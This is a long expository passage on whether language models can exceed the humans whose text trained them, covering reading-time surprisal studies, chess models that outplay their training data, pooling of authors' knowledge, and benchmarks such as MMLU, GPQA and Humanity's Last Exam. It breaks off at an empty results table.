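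People who reread a text don't seem to remember it word for word. In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 360 native English speakers, who each read ten *Guardian* articles and then reread two of them. They compared the time readers spent on each word with its surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word was according to a language model. When a model saw each paragraph only once, its surprisal helped predict rereading times, though less well than first-reading times. When the model saw the paragraph twice, as the rereaders had, surprisal on the second copy fell almost to zero and no longer helped predict rereading times. This happened with all 30 models tested, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The two copies were back to back in the main test, but the result was the same in a check that put other paragraphs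 between them, as there had been for the readers.

Nested sentences strain human memory. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Readers have to remember three nouns and match each to its verb, and they slow down at "ate". Models' probabilities don't account for the full slowdown, which suggests that the competing nouns interfere less with models than with people. People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they match the verb to the nearer noun, and transformers make this mistake much less often.

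Oh and Linzen give a similar explanation for sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. People find these very hard, but models' probabilities imply only mild difficulty, possibly because a model can keep several readings open at once. This case is less clear because readers may also need time to rework the sentence, which a word's probability wouldn't capture.

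### Reading times

Much of the evidence that models' predictions have moved away from people's comes from studies of how long readers spend on each word. According to surprisal theory, the less a reader expects a word, the more effort it takes to process. Researchers estimate how unexpected a word is from its surprisal under a model, which is the number of bits the word adds to the model's loss. If the model's predictions match readers' expectations, readers should slow down on words with high surprisal.

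Studies from 2018 to 2021 found that models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From about 2022, researchers working with larger models and more training text found the opposite. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Meta's OPT), ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used two sets of reading times:

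| Data set | Readers | Text | How researchers timed reading | Reading times analysed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Stories | 181 | 10 stories, 10,245 tokens | Each key press revealed the next word | 770,102 |
| Dundee | 10 | 67 newspaper editorials, 51,501 tokens | Eye tracking | 195,507 |

Oh and Schuler fitted a formula that predicted each reading time from simple facts like the word's length and its position in the sentence. For the eye-tracking data, the formula also included how far the eye had just jumped and whether the reader had looked at the previous word. They then added how unlikely a language model rated the word and measured how much better the new formula fitted the data. In all three model families and both data sets, each larger model improved the fit less than the one before.

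The larger models mispredicted reading times mainly at names, other nouns and adjectives, where readers took longer than the formula predicted. The largest models typically gave these words over four times the probability that the smallest models did. After "Elvis", for example, a large model gives "Presley" almost all the probability. Oh and Schuler conclude that larger models predict such words better than people can. But they also cite evidence that names take people longer to process than common nouns because of the associations they bring to mind, so a reader who pauses at "Presley" may still have expected it.

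To find where the trend reverses, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested eight models from Pythia, an open family whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and had trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Most matched human reading times best after about two billion tokens, when size made no consistent difference. The match then worsened, and by the end of training the larger models matched reading times less well than the smaller ones. Oh and Schuler also trained eight small models of their own, and found that better next-token prediction improved the match up to a certain point and worsened it beyond that. Models of different sizes lay on a single curve, which suggests that the early studies had tested models short of the peak and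 the later ones had tested models past it.

The position of the peak is approximate, and a reviewer pointed out that adding word frequency to the formula might move it. Two billion tokens is also more than ten times the 100 million words a twelve-year-old has experienced, so the best match doesn't come from a human amount of text.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a rival explanation. Readers usually look at a word for less than a quarter of a second, which may be too short for the meaning of the whole passage to affect the time. Reading time may depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the one before. Michaelov and Levy counted word sequences in collections of up to trillions of tokens and compared the counts with the reading times of 470 people. Counts of single words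 and pairs matched the times better than counts of longer sequences. They then tracked three families of models through training, using this data set and another of 14 people reading a novel. In general, a model matched reading times best when its predictions most resembled the simple counts. On this account, stronger models match reading times less well because they use more context than can affect such a brief look, whether or not the reader could have used it too.

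The reversal also depends on the text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same Chinese text and compared them with eye-tracking data from three sources. On a detective novel, larger models matched readers better. On encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model was clearly the worst. On news reports, a middle-sized model was best for the total time readers spent on a word, while smaller ones were best for earlier measures. During training, the models' predictions moved away from simple word counts on all three kinds of text, but this didn't hurt the match on the novel, so Michaelov and Levy's account can't be complete. Zhu and colleagues had only one novel, so they can't say whether its genre made the difference.

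A poor match to reading times is therefore weak evidence by itself that models predict better than people. The guessing-game and repeated-passage experiments show the models' lead more directly, because people had to name the next word.

### Completing sentences

People's expectations look different when they have time to think. In a cloze test, people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) took 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 responses each and compared the answers with the probabilities of Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the opening "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's top answers were hive, swarm, bee, nest and wasp. The largest model's were swarm, bee, colony and two word fragments that probably begin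 "hive" and "wasp".

Larger models generally ranked the answers more like people did, but the match was still far from close. The largest model's correlation with people's answers was 0.49, and words that three in four people gave got a probability of only about 0.25. Some of the missing probability may have gone to words that start a longer phrase, such as "new", which was among a smaller model's top five for the bee sentence. But when Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the probabilities to cover only the words people had given, the model still mostly gave those words too little probability.

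This result is consistent with the reading-time studies, because the two tasks seem to draw on different knowledge. People completing a sentence can consider its whole meaning, and their answers correlated only weakly (0.18) with how often each word follows the previous few words in Wikipedia. Reading times seem to depend heavily on such short-range statistics. The same statistics had a correlation of 0.57 with the probabilities from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but only 0.44 with those from a 2.8-billion-parameter one. A model that relies less on nearby words and more on meaning can therefore match people's considered answers better and their reading times worse.

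The sentences also gave models little chance to use their superior memory. Psychologists wrote them for experiments, and nearly all were seven to ten words long, so there was little earlier text to remember. The test also measures agreement with people's guesses rather than with a correct next word, so a model could do badly on it and still predict real text better than any of the participants.

### Predicting well and writing well

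GPT-2 could out-predict fifty people and still write badly because, as Shlegeris and colleagues pointed out, a writer needs only one sensible continuation.

In the soup example, "hot" followed "too" more often than "salty", "cold" or "thick" did, and the best predictor's loss on that word was 1.75 bits. A writer who always makes the soup salty might give "salty" a probability of 97% and the other three words 1% each. This writer's sentences all make sense, but the writer's loss when predicting other people's soup sentences is about 5 bits.

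A model can predict text better than a person and still write badly, because a small error in prediction can ruin a piece of writing. Suppose a model divides its probability well among the sensible words but always leaves 1% for words that make no sense. This adds only about 0.015 bits per token to its loss. A person who gives the right word half as much probability as the model does has a loss one bit per token higher, so the model is still much the better predictor. But if a program generates 200 tokens by drawing from the model's probabilities, the chance that none of them is nonsense is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Nearly nine in ten passages will contain at least one senseless word, and the model then has to continue from it. The program can reduce these errors by avoiding unlikely words, but that won't give the passage a point if the model has no plan for it.

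Oh and Linzen note that training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to the word that actually came next, so when a fact determines that word, as in the Tupelo example, the best prediction is nearly certain. They suspect that people who don't know the answer spread their expectations over more cities than a model does.

### Prediction scores and reasoning

A model can get a superhuman prediction score without reasoning better than people, because knowing names and idioms and recalling text exactly also lower its loss. An induction head would complete the second copy of a mathematical proof equally well whether or not the proof was valid.

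Loss is also an average over all tokens, and few of them require difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model gives the right answer a probability of about one in a thousand, a surprise of 10 bits. If the model learned to solve every one of these problems, its loss would fall by just 0.01 bits per token. A model could therefore fail every hard problem and still keep nearly all of its lead over people, which Shlegeris and colleagues put at well over half a bit.

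A model that predicts text well may also be reasoning, since some tokens, such as the answer to a new multiplication problem, are very hard to predict without working them out. To find out whether a model has learned to do this, researchers have to measure its accuracy on those tokens separately, using problems whose answers it can't have read.

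## Whether training on human text caps a model at human ability

Yudkowsky gives several examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to support his claim that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The starkest is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and type "8633, 89, 97". A reader who has seen only 8633 has to factor it to predict the rest, which can take 24 trial divisions. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no published method would let existing computers recover them in a practical time.

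A hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, is also easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can make up a sentence, compute its hash, and post the hash followed by the sentence. To predict the sentence from the hash, a model would have to break the function.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers, but he uses such cases to show that predicting a text may take more ability than its writer had. He also gives the more ordinary example of a paper's results section. The scientists who write it have already run the experiment and only need to report what happened, but a model has to predict the results from the methods. It also has to predict news stories about events that nobody could have foreseen, which reporters write after the events happen.

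The essay in AGI Friday develops an example of this kind that its author credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes both down. A weak model would guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving its predictions of many such histories, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

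A writer may also spend an hour on a verse, while the model makes each prediction in a fixed number of steps. Predicting mistakes can also take extra ability. If a pupil always forgets to carry, so that 27 + 15 comes out as 32, a good predictor has to capture both how addition works and what this pupil does wrong.

In *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, Cleo Nardo gives an example closer to what a network might learn. The internet contains many games between chess engines, programs such as Stockfish that play far better than any person. A person may have typed in the moves, but a model can only predict them well if it can choose moves about as well as Stockfish. Nardo therefore regards the whole universe as the author of the internet, with people as the part that types it. To test whether a model has learned to play at this level, Nardo proposes giving it the opening moves of a game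 labelled as Stockfish against Stockfish, playing the move it predicts, and repeating.

Nardo doesn't claim that a language model can become this good at chess, since its architecture might not be able to hold a good engine. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained transformers on Stockfish 16's evaluations of possible moves. The networks then solved hard chess puzzles without searching through future positions. They learned from scores rather than the text of games, so the experiment doesn't reproduce Nardo's case, but it does show that a transformer can learn much of an engine's judgement.

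A commenter on Yudkowsky's post considered a model trained on every human chess game but no engine games. He expected it to predict Magnus Carlsen's moves very well but lose badly to Stockfish. Another commenter replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If each game record names the winner before listing the moves, one can start a new record with "White wins" and ask the model for White's moves, which should be better than average. The first commenter accepted that a future model might beat the best human player this way, but still thought that a model that learned from human games would be much weaker than an engine.

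### An incentive is not an achievement

Most of the critics agreed with Yudkowsky that training on human text doesn't cap a model at human ability. They objected to his reasoning and to how much follows from it.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the claim that GPT's task is harder than "being an actual human". He pointed out that brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory inputs. Astral Codex Ten makes the same comparison. Predicting those inputs perfectly would require understanding everything that affects them, so in the limit the two tasks are equally hard. As an example, Kulveit cited a friend who helped analyse the data that revealed the Higgs boson, work that required a human brain to predict the readings of an enormous particle detector.

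Comparing the tasks at realistic levels of performance doesn't show which is harder either. Kulveit noted that a person couldn't predict web text as well as GPT-4 does, and that GPT-4 couldn't do what a person does all day. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. The guessing games support that narrower claim, which is enough to refute the belief in a ceiling but not to predict how able any model will become.

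Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrated the gap with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player first sees the opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who wins a third of the time has shown no skill. Similarly, the difficulty of perfect text prediction is little evidence of the ability of a model that is still far from it.

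The reward for rare, difficult predictions is also tiny, because loss is an average over all tokens. Training does reward a model for learning to factor, but it rewards slightly better guesses about common words far more. Another commenter objected more broadly that there is no reason to think current architectures can become such good predictors at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of text. The reply was that Yudkowsky was rebutting the claim that imitation rules out superhuman ability, not forecasting what GPT models would achieve.

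Kulveit also doubted the example about mistakes. The simplest way to predict a systematic error, like that of the pupil who never carries, may be to run the same faulty procedure. Random errors are close to unpredictable, so a model with limited resources would gain little by trying to predict them. A model may therefore end up doing much of what the people who wrote its training text did, even if its training would reward something cleverer.

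Christiano asked whether a model thinks in order to predict what a person would write, or whether its most useful thinking happens through predicting what a person would write. He proposed comparing two prompts, one that asks the model how a news story will turn out and one that asks it to continue the text of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people wrote down, and those steps work for the same reason they worked for people. Christiano thought each method would be better in some respects, since models have picked up a great deal about news stories that people never put into words. He expected AI to transform the world well before models came close to perfect prediction, so he thought the answer would have to come from experiments.

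A model that relies on human steps is tied more closely to human methods, but it could still apply them faster, or to more subjects, than any one person.

### Pooling the authors

A model can also outperform every author of its training text by combining their abilities in the right proportions, even if it has no ability that all of them lack.

Let each author a have written a share wₐ of the documents in a collection, and let pₐ(x) be the probability that a document by this author is x. The probability that a document drawn at random from the collection is x is then

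p(x) = Σₐ wₐ·pₐ(x),

where the sum runs over all the authors. This average is the pooled predictor. The soup example showed that the lowest possible loss comes from giving every outcome its true frequency, and in this collection p(x) is the true frequency. An ideal model would therefore learn exactly this distribution.

To see how well it predicts a particular author, b, note that one term in the sum is w_b·p_b(x) and that no term is negative. So p(x) is at least w_b·p_b(x). Turning both sides into bits of surprise gives

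log₂(1/p(x)) ≤ log₂(1/p_b(x)) + log₂(1/w_b).

The pooled predictor's total surprise on a document by b is thus at most log₂(1/w_b) bits more than that of b's own distribution. This limit does not grow with the document's length. With a million equally prolific authors it is about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token in a thousand-token document. The gap between the human players and the language models in the perplexity experiment was more than twenty times that per-token figure.

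The pooled predictor's extra loss stays small because the predictor learns who is writing. To predict the next token, it weights each author a's prediction by wₐ·pₐ(text so far), rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Weight therefore shifts toward authors who would be more likely to write that text. After a page or two, nearly all the weight may be on the actual author, b, and a few authors who write like b.

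No predictor given the same preceding text can have a lower average loss on an author's documents than that author's own distribution. The pooled predictor comes close to this limit for every author, whereas each author's distribution does badly on the other authors' documents.

The formula does not specify how hard these probabilities are to compute. In the list of primes, the writer's distribution gives all its probability to 89 and 97 after "8633", even if the writer doesn't know how to factor a number. A network would need an ability the writer lacks to match this distribution. Matching the pooled predictor can therefore require superhuman ability, even though the predictor is only an average of human writers. A real network has limited size and training, so it will only approximate that average.

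### A botanist and a lawyer

Suppose a botanist and a lawyer have written equal shares of a collection, each writing only about their own field. In botany a tomato is a berry, and in law breaking into a house to steal is burglary. The botanist calls a tomato a "berry" 90% of the time and a "vegetable" the other 10%. The lawyer calls such a break-in "burglary" 90% of the time and "robbery" the other 10%. If they wrote about each other's field, each would use the correct term only 10% of the time.

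If the subject shows who is writing, the pooled predictor uses the botanist's probabilities for tomatoes and the lawyer's for break-ins.

| Predictor | Loss on the botanist's terms | Loss on the lawyer's terms | Average loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botanist | 0.47 bits | 3.00 bits | 1.74 bits | 3.3 |
| Lawyer | 3.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.74 bits | 3.3 |
| Pooled predictor | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.4 |

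Someone who knows the true odds of a 90/10 choice has an expected loss of 0.9·log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1·log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits. Someone who has those odds backwards has an expected loss of 0.9·log₂(1/0.1) + 0.1·log₂(1/0.9) = 3.00 bits. The pooled predictor easily beats both authors on the whole collection, but it contains no botany or law that neither author knew.

The weights matter more if the subject doesn't reveal the author. Suppose either the botanist or the lawyer has written a text that mentions both a tomato and a break-in, and each starts with a weight of one half. The text calls the tomato a berry, which the botanist would do with probability 0.9 and the lawyer with probability 0.1, so the botanist's weight rises to 0.9. The pooled predictor then gives "burglary" a probability of only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Because the author is probably the botanist, it predicts a botanist's mistake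 about law.

The predictor's lower loss does not make it a better writer than the authors in their own fields. A program that generates text about tomatoes by drawing from the pooled probabilities will write "berry" 90% of the time, just as the botanist does. It also gets the legal term right 90% of the time, so its average over both fields is 90%, while each author's is 50%. That breadth may or may not help with a task that needs both fields at once.

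Even this gain in breadth requires that people mostly write about what they know. If the botanist and the lawyer wrote equally often about both subjects and the text gave no clue to the author, the pooled probability of "berry" would be the average of 90% and 10%, so text drawn from it would be right half the time, no better than either author across both subjects. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Transcendence*: if every author is equally likely to have answered any given question, text drawn directly from the pooled probabilities never scores better on average than the best author.

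### Scattered errors and shared errors

Lowering the temperature can make the program right more than 90% of the time. One common method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and after rescaling "berry" has a probability of 98.8%. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always picks the most probable token. It then always writes "berry" for a tomato and "burglary" for a break-in, which makes it more reliable than the botanist and the lawyer in their own fields.

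This works because the botanist's slips are scattered. Lowering the temperature amounts to a majority vote among the pooled predictor's possible answers, which removes an error only if the right answer is still the most common one. Suppose that seven in ten people who write about break-ins call them robberies instead of burglaries. At a temperature of 1, the program writes "burglary" 30% of the time, and near zero it never does. At low temperature, the program therefore always makes the mistake that most authors make, unless something in the text makes a lawyer's wording more likely.

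### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained separate 50-million-parameter networks on games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500, drawn from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each network learned to predict the record of a game one character at a time, without access to the rules of chess, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

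The researchers rated the networks by playing them against Stockfish at three reduced strengths, which they had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on Lichess. Each network played 100 games at each strength and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500. Both needed a low temperature to exceed the top rating of the players they learned from. The gain was large for the network trained on the weaker players, since by the usual rating formula a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

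Zhang and colleagues then used Stockfish's evaluations to find where the improvement came from. They had the 1000-rated network play 100 games at low temperature and compared each move it made with 100 moves drawn from the same position at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to about 40%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the explanation that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder differently, so the vote removes most of the blunders.

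Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network failed because a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes them. As evidence, they found that players in the higher-rated data set varied less in the moves they chose, though they could measure this only in positions that occur often, mostly openings and endgames. All three networks were also the same size, so a limit on how well a network of that size can play from the written moves alone would produce a similar result.

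The experiment shows that a model can outplay every player it learned from, but not that it can outplay strong players. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. A commenter on Nardo's post had already noticed a similar effect in the Maia chess programs, which researchers trained to play like people of particular ratings. As far as he knew, the weaker programs played much better than the people they had learned from.

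In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when pooling experts' knowledge helps. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, replaced the names with fictional ones, and generated paragraphs from simulated experts, each of whom believed some true facts and some false ones. They then trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs and tested it on completing the facts.

When each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts got over 80% of the facts right. About 20 experts gave the true answer to each question, while the other 80 gave scattered false ones, so the true answer was usually the most common. The model reached this accuracy only at a low sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' 20%.

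In another test, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely experts kept to the areas they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert who knew 90% of one area and 10% of another wrote down 90% of the facts that came up in the first and 10% in the second. At the loosest, the same expert wrote down 92% and 28%. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. Accuracy improved as experts kept more closely to their own areas.

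Abreu and colleagues present this as a way past shared misconceptions, since people who know a subject can outweigh those who don't by writing about it more. As they describe the setup, the experts' false beliefs still came from random replacement, so the test shows the benefit of specialists more clearly than it shows a cure for shared mistakes. They also studied a third way a model can exceed the experts, which is to combine facts from several of them to answer a question that none of them could.

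*Chessformer* (2026) aims to reproduce human mistakes instead of removing them. Its model, which is unrelated to the similarly named one that Zhang and colleagues built, predicts a person's move from the position and both players' ratings. It was trained on fast games played on Lichess from January 2023 to July 2025 and is scored by how often its prediction matches the person's move. The intended uses include tutoring and opponents that play like people. Because the model receives the ratings, it doesn't have to infer the players' strength from their moves, and it can give more weight to moves typical of that strength, including mistakes. The same games can therefore train a model to play at or above the level of the people who played them, depending on what information the model gets and how a program chooses moves from its probabilities.

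### Errors that build up

Pooling and low temperature can raise a model's output above the level of the people who wrote its training text, but long outputs may fall below it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that errors accumulate when a model generates text from its own earlier output. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed with him and set out the argument in 2023. During training, a model predicts the next token after text that people wrote. When it generates text, it continues its own writing, which differs a little from anything in its training data, and each new token can increase the difference. A model that is superhuman at predicting the next token therefore may not be able to write a long text well.

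His example was ChatGPT playing chess while writing a commentary. At some point it would state that a player had captured the queen when nobody had. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the situation would be unfamiliar to the model, and it would continue as if the capture had happened. Its moves would then become nonsense.

This worry rests on the previous section's arithmetic, in which a 1% chance of a senseless word at each token left only about 13% of 200-token passages without one. For a passage to have an even chance of containing no error, the rate would have to fall to about 0.07% per token at 1,000 tokens and 0.0007% at 100,000. These figures assume that the model can't recover from an error. If it instead has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 10% chance at each token of getting back, then in the long run it goes off track as often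 as it returns. It is therefore on track ten elevenths of the time, or about 91%, however long the text becomes.

So the outcome depends mostly on whether models can recover from their mistakes. Commenters disagreed about this in 2023. One pointed out that people also write down false steps, then notice and correct them, and he thought ChatGPT could do the same. But the critic had asked ChatGPT whether its chess moves were legal, and it almost never changed its answer unless he told it a move was illegal.

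Another commenter questioned whether a model's own replies are further from its training data than the prompts people type, since the training data contains few prompts either. He suggested testing the objection by playing several games in a row. If errors keep accumulating, each game should be worse than the one before.

The evidence so far counts against the claim that long outputs must deteriorate. Zhang and colleagues' networks played whole games of about 38 moves by continuing their own earlier moves, and two of the networks still outplayed everyone they had learned from. They could retry an illegal move up to four times, which helped, and each game started afresh, so this did not test several games in a row. In July 2026, an enthusiastic user writing in AGI Friday judged that a week's access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would get more done than a full-time junior software developer.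 This is one person's impression, but work of that length requires a model to build on a great deal of its own output.

Two developments help explain the change. Post-training uses text the model has written itself, so its own output is no longer unfamiliar, and developers can reward replies that notice and correct an error. Assistants can also use tools. A model can run a program it has written and read any error message, which gives it information that doesn't depend on its earlier text being right. LeCun's objection may still apply to a base model that generates long texts without such training or tools, and the chance of an error somewhere in an answer does grow with its length.

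### Rewards other than agreement with the text

Reinforcement learning is another way for a model to surpass the people who wrote its training text. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right. Reinforcement learning can reward answers that work, even if they don't resemble anything a person wrote.

Zhang and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and far surpassed earlier champion engines. Because it used no human games, human skill did not limit how well it could play. By contrast, a rating of 1500 was a good result for the networks that learned from human games on Lichess.

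The approach depends on having a reliable score. A chess game has a winner, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Many other tasks, such as writing an essay, have no such check, so developers often rely on human judgements. One commenter on Nardo's post argued that a model's improvement would then be limited by the intelligence of the feedback process. The raters have to be able to recognize a good answer, but they don't have to be able to produce it, since judging a proof is often easier than finding one.

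In the botany example, pre-training alone would lead the model to call a tomato whatever most writers in that context called it. A rater with a botany textbook could teach it to write "berry" even if nine in ten writers got this wrong. Raters who made the same mistake would reward "vegetable" and strengthen the error.

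## How much one model knows across fields

The botanist and the lawyer in the last section each knew one subject, and the predictor that pooled their writing contained knowledge of both. Real training text comes from authors in nearly every subject, so a model could gain specialist knowledge of far more fields than a person has time to learn.

### Why people specialise

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that people specialise because there is more and more to learn. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate, so as knowledge grows, it becomes harder to learn enough to add to it. Would-be inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower area, which makes them depend on colleagues.

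In his model, an inventor who chooses an area of breadth b in a field of knowledge depth D must learn an amount b × D. The cost of this education is (b × D) raised to a positive power. If the depth doubles and inventors spend no more on education, each can cover only half the breadth.

Jones looked for these responses in about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technology categories. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he checked how often inventors who worked alone changed field from one patent to the next. They became about 6% less likely to do so each decade.

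Fields also differed at any given time. Patents that rested on a larger tree of earlier patents tended to have more inventors, and their solo inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. However, the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every category. Jones explains this by assuming that people consider income when they choose careers. If one field required much more education for the same pay, fewer people would enter it, so inventors in fields with more earlier work to learn narrow their expertise instead of studying longer.

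The trends fit Jones's theory, but the measurements are indirect. He found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample. His figure for specialisation covers only people who patented again within three years, and teams could have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication. He also describes the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor started with an architecture but could not turn it into a working chip, and according to the history he quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

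This limit is much looser for a language model because it reads and retains so much. Jones also points out that knowledge, unlike a machine, does not pass easily from one person to another. But a developer can copy a trained network like any other file, so the training has to happen only once.

### One model against many specialists

Researchers usually estimate breadth by testing a model on many subjects and comparing its score with the scores of people who know each subject well, though the evidence on human performance is often weak. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced one of the best-known tests, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

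The paper gives an expert score of 89.8%, but this is an estimate, and no group of experts took the test. The researchers started from 95th-percentile scores on the exams that the questions came from, such as around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where no such score was available, they made an educated guess. The estimate therefore describes a hypothetical committee with a top candidate for each subject.

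Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by January 2025 (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). One model therefore matched the committee's estimated average, which no member could be expected to do alone. But an average doesn't show how many subjects the model knows at a specialist's level. A model that scored 98% in 47 subjects and 52% in the other ten would average 89.9%, slightly above the committee's average, and still be far below a specialist in those ten.

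GPQA has a better human baseline, because people took it. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not easily give the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, reports that experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

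Each question has four options, so blind guessing would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the outsiders' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, and the experts' score of 65% means they knew about 53%. Even with half an hour on the web, the outsiders did much worse than the experts, who had years of training.

A physicist who got 65% in physics and 34% in each of the other two subjects would average 44%. A model that got 65% in all three would lead by 21 points through breadth alone. We would learn little about the model's depth or breadth by comparing it with an average adult, who would presumably do no better than the skilled outsiders.

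Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The 65% that experts scored on the full test is therefore not comparable to a model's Diamond score. The two checkers got every Diamond question right because of how the questions were selected, and a new expert would score between 65% and 100%. Suppose experts have a 90% chance on half of the original questions and a 40% chance on the other half, which averages 65%. Keeping only the questions that two experts both got right would leave mostly the easier ones, and a third expert would score about 82% on them.

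GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. In 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* reported that leading models had reached or exceeded human level on both GPQA and MMLU, though Scale AI was presenting a harder test that it had helped to make. Two likely sources of a late-2026 score have moved on to other tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the charts for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* don't include it. Without a current model score or a new expert score on Diamond, GPQA supports the claim that one model has matched specialists in three sciences, but it can't show how far models now lead, if they do.

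### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and graduate degree holders, wrote the questions. One asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes.

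Writers could submit a question only if several leading models had tried it and failed. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, which left about 13,000 questions for human reviewers. The paper acknowledges that this filter partly explains the low scores at launch. No similar filter removed questions that human experts found easy.

The paper describes a large gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but its main text reports no test of human experts. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) nonetheless puts experts at around 90% in their own domains, and *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, gives a figure of more than 90%. Neither identifies the people who took the test.

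It is probably too high for a specialist answering questions someone else wrote. GPQA's experts got 65% on questions in their own field, and many HLE questions are narrower. An ornithologist who works on owls may never have thought about the tendons in a hummingbird's tail. The question's writer knew the answer, but a writer can start from an obscure fact and build a question around it, as with the list of primes.

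Scores have risen quickly. In the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, Jeon Hye-jin (2026) reported the results that the Center for AI Safety had published by January 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

| Published | Who ran the test | Questions | Best model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
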